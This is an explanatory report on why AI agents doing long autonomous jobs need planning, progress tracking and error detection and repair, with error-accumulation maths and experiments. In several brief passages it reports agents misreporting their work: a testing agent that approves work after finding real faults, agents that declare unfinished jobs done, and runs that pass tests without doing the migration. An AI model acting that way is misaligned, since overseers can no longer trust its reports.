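# Reasoning, self-checking and error correction as requirements for long autonomous work by AI agents

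## What an agent has to do to work alone for a long time

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next) run in a loop. The model chooses an action, receives the result and continues until it stops or something stops it. Companies use agents to write software, analyse data and operate other programs, often for hours with nobody watching. To work alone for that long, an agent must not only be able to do each part of a job but also break the goal into parts, keep track of what it has finished, and notice and repair its own mistakes. These abilities matter more in longer jobs, because even a small chance of error at each step adds up over hundreds of steps. They also help determine an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need.

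The word "reasoning" is too broad to be useful here because people often use it for all of this, as a single job shows.

### One job from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to move its ordering software from Oracle Database, a commercial product, to PostgreSQL, which is free. The database itself stores about three hundred of the software's routines, such as one that looks up a customer's discount and another that adds up an invoice. The two products use different dialects of the same query language, so an agent has to translate most of these routines rather than copy them. It gets the code, a running copy of the old system and a single instruction to move the project to PostgreSQL without changing what it does.

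A model produces only text, so it needs other software to carry out actions. A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory, instructions and the loop. When the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output. A step usually consists of a thought, an action and the resulting observation, and the trajectory is the full ordered record of the steps. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome. An agent may end by writing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

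Our agent starts with planning, which means deciding which steps to take and in what order. It lists the routines, works out which ones call which others, and puts the ones that depend on nothing else first. Next comes execution, which means carrying out the steps already decided. The agent translates a routine, loads it into PostgreSQL, and goes on to the next. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) adds knowledge to these two, meaning information about the kinds of steps and how to combine them. An agent may plan well and work carefully and still not know that Oracle and PostgreSQL treat a certain statement differently.

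Somewhere past the hundredth routine, the trajectory outgrows the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. The scaffold then has to cut or summarise the older steps, and the agent loses whatever drops out unless it wrote it down. So the agent keeps a progress file recording which routines it has translated and tested, and what it decided about date formats. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, complain that the field confuses the number of steps a task needs, the amount of text a model can attend to, and whether information lasts from one session to the next. An agent with good notes can get through a very long job on a short context window, but even a huge window is little help if the agent starts every session from nothing. Oh and Ortman (2026), in *Using coding agents on a migration*, reviewed their prompts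 after moving a billing data store at the software company Temporal, and counted writing things down for future sessions among the clearest gains.

The mistake is in the discount routine, which fetches one row and stores it in a variable. If the customer has no such row, Oracle raises an error, and the ordering software then charges full price. PostgreSQL by default raises no error and stores NULL, the marker for a missing value. Arithmetic on a NULL gives another NULL, so the customer gets an invoice without a total. The translated routine still loads and runs, and the agent marks it "done" in the progress file.

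Real agents make this mistake. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports that two translations by an Oracle-to-PostgreSQL agent silently returned NULL where Oracle raises an error. It also explains that loading proves little because PostgreSQL accepts a function's body without looking up what the body refers to. Grynets, Babenko and colleagues (2026) checked translations that PostgreSQL had accepted against the output of a real Oracle system in *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?*, which shares some of these measurements. Before a round of fixes, 9 of 93 translations were wrong, and afterwards 25 of 114 were.

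To find the mistake, the agent needs a verifier, which is anything that checks whether work is correct, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a person or another model. PostgreSQL's acceptance check is a weak verifier. A better one runs the old and new systems on the same orders and compares the invoices. The invoices differ for a customer with no discount, and that difference is external feedback, which is information from outside the model about whether the work is right. If the agent set up the comparison itself, this is also self-verification, which is the agent checking its own work by reasoning or running tests. The terms overlap because external feedback refers to where the information comes from, while self-verification refers to who does the checking.

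If an agent changes its translation after only rereading it, that is intrinsic self-correction, because the agent has had no external feedback. Here rereading would probably fail, since an agent that lacked the knowledge to avoid the mistake also lacks the knowledge to notice it. Comparing invoices works even if the agent doesn't know the difference between the two products. Tests that the agent writes for itself do produce a result from outside the model, but they can repeat the agent's mistake. An agent that believes a missing row should give NULL will write a test that expects NULL. *CodeMeepo* (2026), which describes a multi-agent system for migrating code, gives such tests little weight because they come from the same agent as the code. Its designers rely on an acceptance suite that somebody else wrote and that they freeze before the migration begins.

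Repairing the error takes more than correcting one invoice. The agent has to trace the blank total back to the discount routine, add the keyword that makes PostgreSQL raise an error as Oracle does, look for the same statement in the other routines, run the comparison again and correct the progress file. A good repair can look like a setback. In the runs that *Beyond Leaderboards* describes, teaching the agent how Oracle's statement behaves lowered the number of accepted translations, because the two that had returned NULL now raised an error, as the originals did.

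### Five abilities under one name

To work alone for a long time, an agent has to break down its goal, carry out the steps, track partial progress, and detect and repair errors. An agent can have some of these abilities and lack others.

It is easy to find examples of AI models carrying out work that people have broken down for them. Wakim, in *How we migrated a live routing system using AI-assisted refactoring*, describes how the monitoring company Datadog moved a live service onto PostgreSQL. Engineers designed the new data model by hand, then gave AI models one piece of code at a time, together with the old version, the new design and a failing test. The models did well on pieces of that size. On broader tasks, they invented interfaces that did not exist and wrote code that compiled but behaved wrongly. The project also shows models repairing faults without having to detect them, because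 the tests did that. This is one team's account of its own work, with no comparison group, but it makes clear what the engineers, the tests and the models each did.

An agent can do each step correctly and still lose track of what remains. It might translate each routine correctly but, once the scaffold has summarised its history, report success with sixty routines still to do. Chen and colleagues name declaring a half-finished job done as a typical failure of long runs. An agent can also track its progress accurately when the work itself is wrong. A guide to large code migrations from Anthropic (2026) recommends counting a file as done when the translated file exists on disk. This rule makes it easy to resume after an interruption, but on its own it would count our faulty discount routine as done. The guide leaves correctness to later stages.

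Researchers can also measure error detection and repair separately. The error detection rate is the share of wrong work that a check flags as wrong. The repair rate is the share of detected errors that the agent then fixes. An Anthropic engineer who wrote about scaffolds for long programming jobs had one Claude agent test what another had built. In early runs, the testing agent found real faults, then reasoned its way to treating them as minor and approved the work. A higher detection rate would not have helped in those runs, because the faults already found were not getting fixed.

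*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on moving 20 real software projects to a new language, framework, platform or build tool. The agents had to replace the old technology and keep the software's behaviour the same. They could compare their work with the original system but never saw the tests that graded them. Of 520 runs, 88 did the migration and passed every fixed test, 252 did the migration but broke something, and 30 passed every fixed test without doing the migration. Six other agents then spent an hour each looking for remaining differences from the original in those 88 runs, and found some in 60.

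So the agent left a fault in most of the runs that looked perfect, although it had the means to check for one. The program is left broken whether the agent missed the fault or noticed it and could not fix it, so we can only tell which happened from the trajectory, not from these counts.

### Written reasoning and training on checkable answers

Many current models use chain-of-thought reasoning, writing out intermediate steps before they answer. A model produces text in small pieces and does a limited amount of computation for each piece. If it must immediately name the routine to translate first, it has very little computation to work with. If it first writes down which routine calls which, each line becomes part of its context, and later lines can build on it or correct it. On a simple task of keeping a running sum, Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps without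 written reasoning, while R1, its reasoning version, managed more than a hundred. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised by the legal blog Inside Privacy, credits reasoning models with better results in mathematics, coding and science, but also finds that models are less reliable on projects with many steps. Written reasoning is not a dependable record of how a model reached its answer, so a model that writes "I have checked this" may not have done so.

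Reinforcement learning on checkable answers trains models to reason by having them attempt many problems. A program checks each answer, and training makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. In mathematics the check may compare a number with the known solution; in programming it may run a test suite. Nobody has to write example reasoning for the model to imitate, and if going back over a line leads to more correct answers, training makes that habit more common. The method is harder to apply to long jobs, because one verdict at the end of three hundred routines contains little information about which steps led to success or failure. Chen and colleagues describe a line of research that tries to reward single steps instead, and how much work this takes when done by hand. One well-known study on mathematics problems, by Lightman and colleagues, needed 800,000 human labels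 for individual steps. The reward is also only as good as the check. If no test includes a customer without a discount, the translation that returns NULL gets the same reward as the correct one.

### What "prerequisite" could mean

The claim that long autonomous work requires these abilities can be read in at least three ways. The model itself may need them, and nothing outside it can substitute for them. The system as a whole may need them, in which case a scaffold, a test suite or a person can supply them. Or they may make the work faster or better without being necessary.

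Datadog's project shows that a system can need an ability that the model itself does not have to provide. A separate service compared the answers of the old and new systems every 30 seconds for weeks before the team switched over. Anthropic's migration guide calls a strong "judge" a prerequisite and tells readers to try the judge on deliberately broken code to make sure the code fails. Even a strong judge misses some errors. When an Anthropic engineer used Claude to port Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another, the new version passed the whole existing test suite before the team adopted it. The port had still broken 19 things that used to work, which were discovered only afterwards.

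Newer models can also take over work that the scaffold used to do. The Anthropic engineer who built the testing agent treats each part of a scaffold as an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and these assumptions went out of date quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as its context window filled, so the scaffold had to clear the context and pass notes to a fresh agent. Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, so the engineer removed the resets. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the work into short stages. The engineer kept the testing agent, which was unnecessary overhead on jobs the model could do reliably alone but still worth using on harder ones. Whether a job needs an outside check or only benefits from one therefore depends on how hard the job is for the model.

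Evidence is mixed on whether scaffolds matter less as models improve. *Beyond the Model* (2026) finds that the gains from complex scaffolds on software tasks generally shrink with stronger models. But *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison in which Starace predicted the same pattern and found the opposite: on the harder questions of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, the most capable model gained the most from its scaffold. The type of difficulty may matter. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports that its scaffold helped less on tasks that depended on one particular skill of the model, such as visual perception or mathematical reasoning, than on tasks where the difficulty was completing a long job reliably. Chen and colleagues count measuring how much the model and the scaffold each contribute among the field's most consequential open measurement problems.

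All the evidence about long autonomous work, from mathematical models to records of real projects, has to be read with these three meanings in mind. If an agent gets our migration through a test suite on the twentieth attempt, it has shown that it can repair errors that the tests detect. To learn whether it could have found them alone, we need runs in which nothing else checked for errors.

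## How errors accumulate over many steps, and what correction changes

Suppose an agent translates all three hundred routines of the ordering software with nothing checking its work, and gets each one right 99% of the time. On average it makes only three mistakes, but the chance that it makes none is 0.99^300, or about 5%. In general, if p is the step accuracy, meaning the probability of getting a single step right, the chance of completing n steps without an error is p^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

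Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and, at the time, Meta, used this arithmetic to argue against language models in general. In a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) applied it to tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model produces one at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. On the slide, he called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The calculation assumes that errors at different tokens are independent, which LeCun called "a very strong assumption" in an interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

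A commenter on the LessWrong post *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* answered that a model can write down a wrong estimate, revise it and still finish with the right answer. A wrong token therefore need not ruin everything after it. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects to the assumption of a single error rate, and argues that a small number of key tokens carry most of the risk. If an answer of 10,000 tokens has 50 key ones, each with a 1% chance of error, and the rest are safe, the answer is correct about 60% of the time. If every token had a 1% chance of error, a correct answer would be practically impossible. But this only changes what counts as a step. If doubling the length of a job doubles the number of key decisions, it still squares the chance of getting them all right.

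### From step accuracy to horizon length

Sinha and colleagues turn the formula round and ask how many steps a model can complete at a chosen success rate, s. This number is the horizon length, H, and it is the point at which p^H has fallen to s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets 90% of its steps right has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 99% accuracy, the task can be about 69 steps long, and at 99.9% about 693. When errors are rare, this number of steps is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so an agent with a tenth of the error rate can do a job about ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues warn that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is, because an improvement from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to a single-step score.

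The formula gives a much shorter horizon when results must be reliable. An agent with a step accuracy of 99.9% has a horizon of 693 steps at 50% success, but only 10 steps at 99% success.

The derivation assumes that each step has the same chance of success whatever happened before it, and that the agent never corrects anything, so a single error ruins the job. Sinha and colleagues adopt both assumptions only for illustration, and they found in their own experiments that step accuracy falls as a job goes on. Part of the fall comes from self-conditioning, in which a model makes more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes. Self-conditioning begins only after the first mistake, so it cannot affect the chance of a perfect run. It matters for agents that can recover, because they have to keep working with their mistakes in their context.

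### Detection, repair and false alarms

Now let the agent check each step. An error remains unless the check flags it and the agent then fixes it. If d is the error detection rate and r is the repair rate, both of these happen with probability d × r, and the error rate falls from e to

e(1 − dr)

With an error rate of 1% per step, an agent's horizon at 50% success is 69 steps. If it finds 60% of its errors and repairs half of those, it removes only 30% of all errors, and the horizon grows to about 99 steps. If both rates are 95%, the horizon grows to about 711. Because the rates multiply, a high rate for one cannot make up for a low rate for the other. An agent that repairs half of the errors it finds would only double its horizon even if it found every error.

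Checks also flag work that was right, and the agent may then break it. Let f be the false alarm rate, the share of correct steps that the check flags, and let b be the share of those steps that the agent goes on to damage. The error rate after checking becomes

e(1 − dr) + (1 − e)fb

The first part counts the errors that survive and the second counts the new ones. Checking does more harm than good when the agent creates more errors than it removes, which happens when

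(1 − e)fb > edr

At a 1% error rate, an agent takes 99 correct steps for every wrong one, so even a low rate of false alarms does a lot of damage. The last two rows of this table assume that the check flags 1% of correct steps and that the agent turns half of those into errors.

| Errors detected | Detected errors repaired | False alarms | Remaining error per step | Horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
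| No check | – | – | 1.00% | 69 steps |
| 60% | 50% | None | 0.70% | 99 steps |
| 95% | 50% | None | 0.53% | 132 steps |
| 60% | 95% | None | 0.43% | 161 steps |
| 95% | 95% | None | 0.10% | 711 steps |
| 60% | 50% | 1% | 1.20% | 58 steps |
| 95% | 95% | 1% | 0.59% | 117 steps |

With false alarms, the weaker check leaves the agent worse off than no check. The stronger check still helps, but the agent's horizon drops from 711 steps to 117.

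*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) derived the same formula and tested it on models answering chemistry questions. A program looked up each molecular formula in a database and, if the model had got it wrong, supplied the right one and asked again. The models started with an error rate of 22%. With a detection rate of 82% and a repair rate of 97%, and leaving out false alarms, the equation predicts that 4.5% of answers should stay wrong, and 4% did. Because the rates came from the same runs as the result, the match confirms the arithmetic but does not show that the rates would be the same on other work.

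The same researchers added a second check, which flagged an answer if the model gave different answers on repeated attempts. For one type of chemical value, this raised detection of wrong answers from 19% to about 95%, but the error rate did not fall. The check did not provide correct values to replace the wrong ones, and it also flagged 94% of one model's correct answers.

*The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) shows that checking helps only if d/f, the ratio of the detection rate to the false alarm rate, exceeds (1 − e)b / er. Here e is the share of steps that are wrong, b is the chance that the agent breaks a correct step after a false alarm, and r is the chance that it repairs a wrong step after a detection. If b and r are equal and half the agent's steps are right, the check helps as long as it flags wrong steps at a higher rate than right ones. If 99% of the steps are right,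 it must flag wrong steps at more than 99 times the rate of right ones. A more accurate agent therefore needs a more selective check, and without one it should leave its work unchanged.

In tests on *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials science questions, five models reviewed their own answers without outside help and made 342 answers worse and 233 better. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and by 1.1% on hard ones, where the models had fewer correct answers to change.

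Repeating the check does not solve the problem. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) models repeated self-correction with a chance of fixing a wrong answer and a chance of spoiling a right one that both stay constant across rounds. Under this model, accuracy settles at a level that does not depend on its starting value, which in the symbols used here is dr / (dr + fb). For the weaker check with false alarms, that level is about 98.4%, below the agent's 99% accuracy before any checking.

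### Checkpoints

An agent can also recover from an error without repairing it, by going back to a saved copy of its work and trying again. In a job of 1,000 steps with a step accuracy of 99%, the chance of a perfect run is about 1 in 23,000. If the agent finds out only at the end of each run whether anything is wrong, and starts again from scratch if so, it needs about 23 million steps on average to complete the job without error.

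A perfect check and a saved copy after every 50 steps let the agent repeat only the segment that contains an error. The agent completes a 50-step segment without error about 60.5% of the time, so each segment takes 50 / 0.605 steps on average, or about 83, and all twenty take about 1,650. The agent's accuracy at each step is unchanged, so the whole saving comes from finding errors early and being able to return to a saved copy.

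Real checks miss some errors, so suppose these miss 40% of wrong segments. Out of 1,000 attempts at a segment, 605 are right and 395 are wrong, and 158 of the wrong ones pass the check. The check therefore accepts 763 segments, of which only 79% are right. The chance that all twenty accepted segments are right is about 1%. The agent also finishes sooner than it would with perfect checks, after about 1,310 steps, because it repeats less work, so judging checks only by the number of steps would favor the less accurate ones.

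Checking more often hardly improves this result. If the agent checks after every step and still misses 40% of errors, the chance that the whole job is right rises only to just under 2%. For a 50% chance of a correct job with a check every 50 steps, the checks could miss no more than about 5% of wrong segments. So frequent checks save effort, but the quality of the final result depends mainly on the share of errors they miss.

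Checkpoints also help only if the agent can undo its actions. The migration agent can restore yesterday's code but cannot take back an invoice a customer has already received.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. In lectures in 1952, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine whose parts sometimes fail could still carry out a long computation reliably. His answer, published in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), was that it can if the parts fail rarely enough.

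The basic device, as *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) explains, is a gate that takes three inputs and outputs whichever value appears at least twice. If three copies of a part each fail independently with probability p, the majority is wrong only when two or three of them fail. The probability of that is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If an agent gets each step wrong 1% of the time, doing every step three times and taking the majority answer lowers the error rate to about 0.03% per step, provided the errors are independent. The agent's horizon, meaning the number of steps it has a 50% chance of completing without an error, rises from 69 to about 2,300, for three times the work.

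This assumes a voting gate that never fails. Lyons analysed computers built from triplicated modules, including the case where the voting circuits are imperfect too. If the gate also fails 1% of the time, the output of one vote is wrong slightly more than 1% of the time, so a single vote gains nothing. Over a long computation, however, voting at every stage holds the error rate near 1% however many stages there are. Without voting, errors would build up until the output was little better than a coin toss. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) describes this alternation between computing and correcting as the hallmark of von Neumann's construction.

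The method breaks down when parts fail too often, because the correcting stages then add errors faster than they remove them. For a machine that only has to preserve one bit through repeated three-way votes, the limit is a failure rate of one in six. No design can raise the limit indefinitely. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) cites a proof by Pippenger that formulas, a simple kind of circuit, cannot reliably compute every function if their gates have at most three inputs and each gate fails at least a third of the time.

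All of these results assume independent failures. Suppose that on one step in a thousand, all three copies make the same mistake, while each copy is still wrong 1% of the time overall. The horizon with voting then falls from about 2,300 steps to about 560. Adding voters cannot raise it above 693 steps, because voting cannot correct a mistake that every voter makes.

Copies of a language model have had the same training, so they are likely to share mistakes. If the migration agent wrongly assumes that a missing discount should give NULL, three copies of it will probably produce the same wrong translation. Using different models does not fully solve this. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, which come from different companies, solved each of a set of mathematics problems. Their success rates had a correlation of 0.80, meaning that the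 two models largely had trouble with the same problems.

Models that judge answers also tend to make the same mistakes. On the benchmark MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Iyengar also works out when adding judges makes the results worse. A majority vote amplifies the verdict most judges already tend to give, so it can raise the acceptance rates of both right and wrong answers. If it raises the rate for wrong answers by a larger factor, a smaller share of the accepted answers is right. This happened with real judges on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a benchmark of science questions. Voting is more promising where steps are small and mistakes tend to differ between attempts, as in an experiment where models used voting to complete a puzzle of a million steps.

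### Easy checks and repeated attempts

A verifier that works differently from the agent can catch mistakes that every copy of the agent would make. It is most useful when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, as when a program can test for some property of a right answer without being able to find the answer itself. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take an enormous amount of work, but multiplying them together to check takes an instant. Similarly, a proof checker applies fixed rules to each line of a proof and does not need to come up with the idea behind it.

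Comparing invoices from the old and new ordering systems is also easier than translating the discount routine. A single mismatch shows that something has changed, but even a thousand matches don't guarantee that the next customer's invoice will match. For some goals, such as code that will be easy to maintain, judging the result may take as much skill as producing it.

When checking an answer takes little computing power, an agent can resample, generating new attempts until one passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) explains why this has a limit. A proof checker accepts only correct proofs, so extra attempts can only help. But a test suite also passes some wrong programs, and more attempts don't improve the tests. However much computing power the agent has, the accuracy of its submitted answers cannot exceed the share of passing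 answers that are right.

If the agent gets a task right with probability p, and the tests pass every right answer and detect a share d of the wrong ones, Iyengar's formula puts this ceiling at

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

This is also where the 79% for an accepted segment in the checkpoint example comes from. With tests that catch 90% of wrong answers, the ceiling is about 71% on a task that the agent gets right one time in five, and 9% on a task that it gets right one time in a hundred. Passing the same tests is therefore much weaker evidence of success when the task is hard for the agent.

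Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on two sets of short programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used a much more thorough set of tests to check whether those programs were right. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger models. Some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

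Each right program then earned a reward, and each wrong program that passed incurred a penalty. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty, and it could be zero when the penalty for wrong programs was large enough. Tasks that remain after several failed attempts are mostly hard ones, where a passing program is more likely to have passed by luck. The models and exercises are old, so the exact numbers may not carry over to current agents, but the ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any verifier that accepts wrong work.

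Repeated attempts also help less than the average success rate suggests. In the data that Iyengar analysed, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved a mathematics problem 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer 96% of the time. Calculated from the model's actual success rate on each problem, the figure is 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. With many more attempts, it produced at least one right answer for 98% of the problems, but choosing its most common answer was right for only about 43%. An agent therefore also needs a way to recognise the right answer among its attempts.

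### Ord's half-life model

For most real tasks, nobody can say how many steps there are or how accurate each one is. The philosopher Toby Ord avoided this problem in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) by measuring tasks by how long they take people. He used results from METR, a research organisation that had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed people doing them. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a human. Its success rate would then decay with task length as a radioactive substance decays with time, and its half-life would be its 50% time horizon.

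If T is the half-life, the chance of success on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T). The time horizon at any other success rate s is

T × ln(s) / ln(0.5)

The calculation is the same as for horizon length, with minutes in place of steps. It predicts that the 80% time horizon is about a third of the 50% one, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a half-life of two hours could complete tasks of about 39 minutes with 80% success, but only tasks of less than two minutes with 99% success. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

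Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many parts which must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The second inference is weak, because an agent that promptly repairs a constant share of its errors also fails at a constant rate, e(1 − dr). Its success rate falls on the same kind of curve, with a longer half-life, so one cannot tell from the curve's shape whether an agent makes few mistakes or makes many and repairs most of them.

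The evidence would count against a constant failure rate if the 80% time horizon consistently differed from a third of the 50% one, if doubling a task's length didn't square the chance of success, or if the risk of failure changed as the agent got further into a task. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% time horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, while Ord's model predicts about three times shorter. Ord also noticed that people did better on long tasks than the model predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at twelve hours, but their actual success rate was above 20%.

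In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate, persuaded by a reanalysis of METR's data. The reanalysis used a more flexible curve, with a parameter k for how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is lower. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for the AI models and 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, an agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours would have a 99% time horizon of about six seconds, compared with two minutes in the original model. Another curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% time horizon about twenty times as long as the k = 0.6 curve does, and Ord concluded that such figures are "deeply uncertain". METR does not report 99% time horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, and very short ones, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons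 of Frontier AI Models* explains.

The failure rate may only appear to fall with task length because the average mixes easy and hard tasks, a possibility Ord raised in a 2025 footnote. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of all one-hour tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, and its failure rate is constant within each task. Its average success rate at one hour is 50%. On two-hour tasks of the same two kinds, it succeeds 81% and 1% of the time, an average of 41%. If every one-hour task had a 50% success rate, the two-hour average would be 25%, so the mixed average makes the failure rate seem to fall.

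Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's cannot separate these explanations and shows that repeated runs can help. In the example, the chance that two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed is 41%, the same as the chance that one run succeeds at two hours. One success at two hours would be more likely than two successes at one hour if the failure rate fell within a task, and less likely if it rose. Zhao made this comparison with METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For five of the strongest models in the older set of results, including o3 and GPT-5, the evidence suggested a rising rate. In the newer set, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

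These conclusions assume that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which the data cannot confirm. An apparent rise could also mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. Zhao argues that settling this requires experiments on the same task at several lengths.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) comes closer to this by generating tasks of controlled length, with 10,664 trajectories in all. It tested whether success declined at a constant failure rate per step, in a straight line, or suddenly after a certain length. The constant rate fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success dropped suddenly, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a critical length. For those combinations, step accuracy measured on short tasks would not have predicted the failure on longer ones.

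## Experiments that separate planning from carrying out a plan

When an agent fails at a long job, it may have chosen the wrong steps or made a mistake carrying out the right ones, and the result alone rarely shows which. Researchers can separate the two by giving a model a correct plan, so that any remaining mistakes are in execution.

### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues built a very simple task of this kind. The model gets a dictionary that pairs common five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99, and a running total that starts at zero. At each turn it receives a word, looks up the number, adds it to the total and reports the new total. The words are the plan and the dictionary contains all the knowledge the model needs, so it only has to carry out the steps.

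Seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), answered without written reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen to 50% until about turn 69. Larger models lasted longer, although the task required no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked.

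The models also became less accurate as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so wrong totals from earlier turns don't explain the decline. The remaining possible explanations were that the context had grown longer and that it contained the models' own mistakes.

To find out, the researchers rewrote the record of each model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the record was perfect, because of the length of the context. With the length held constant, accuracy dropped further as the record got worse, because of the mistakes themselves. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning.

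Larger models had only the second problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the earlier turns contained no errors, but got worse as the share of errors in those turns rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a list of wrong totals is another wrong total. Larger models are better at picking up patterns in their context, including patterns of errors. The experiment shows the effect clearly but does not test this explanation.

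The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had rewarded them for right answers rather than likely continuations. Another is that the setup removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so they approached each turn afresh. Their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, and models without reasoning also improved when the researchers deleted all but the most recent turns. So the reasoning models may have stayed accurate by ignoring their earlier mistakes, without detecting them. Ignoring earlier turns works for a running sum, where the latest total contains everything the next step needs, but an agent migrating a database needs its earlier decisions.

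Asking the models to verify the previous total at each turn, and recalculate it if necessary, helped little. The Gemma3 models began writing out their reasoning and did better at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while recalculating.

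In another test, the models received all the words at once and had to report only the final sum. Each model's score was the longest list it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If step accuracy were constant, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps, and Claude's about one in 2,000. But step accuracy and self-correction can't be separated in these results, because a model could make a mistake in its reasoning and correct it before answering.

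### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A few months earlier, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, had started a public argument about similar failures. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size, checking every move with a simulator. In Towers of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line have to swap sides. In River Crossing, actors and their talent agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

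On every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, which was around eight disks in Towers of Hanoi. As the models approached that point, they also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. When the researchers put a solution algorithm in the prompt for Towers of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, the models still failed at about the same sizes. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models do not develop problem-solving abilities that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

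A small, constant error rate can cause a collapse like this without any sudden loss of ability. A model with a 99% chance of getting each move right solves a five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, 73% of the time. With seven disks the figure is 28%, and with nine it is 0.6%. Success falls this sharply because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A constant error rate can't explain everything, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve.

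The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen pointed out that the models had been given zero marks for unsolvable puzzles, since River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same objection. Lawsen also argued that models were running into output limits, or stopping early to keep their answers short. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Several models did very well when asked instead for a program that solves Towers of Hanoi with 15 disks, though Lawsen could afford only a few trials.

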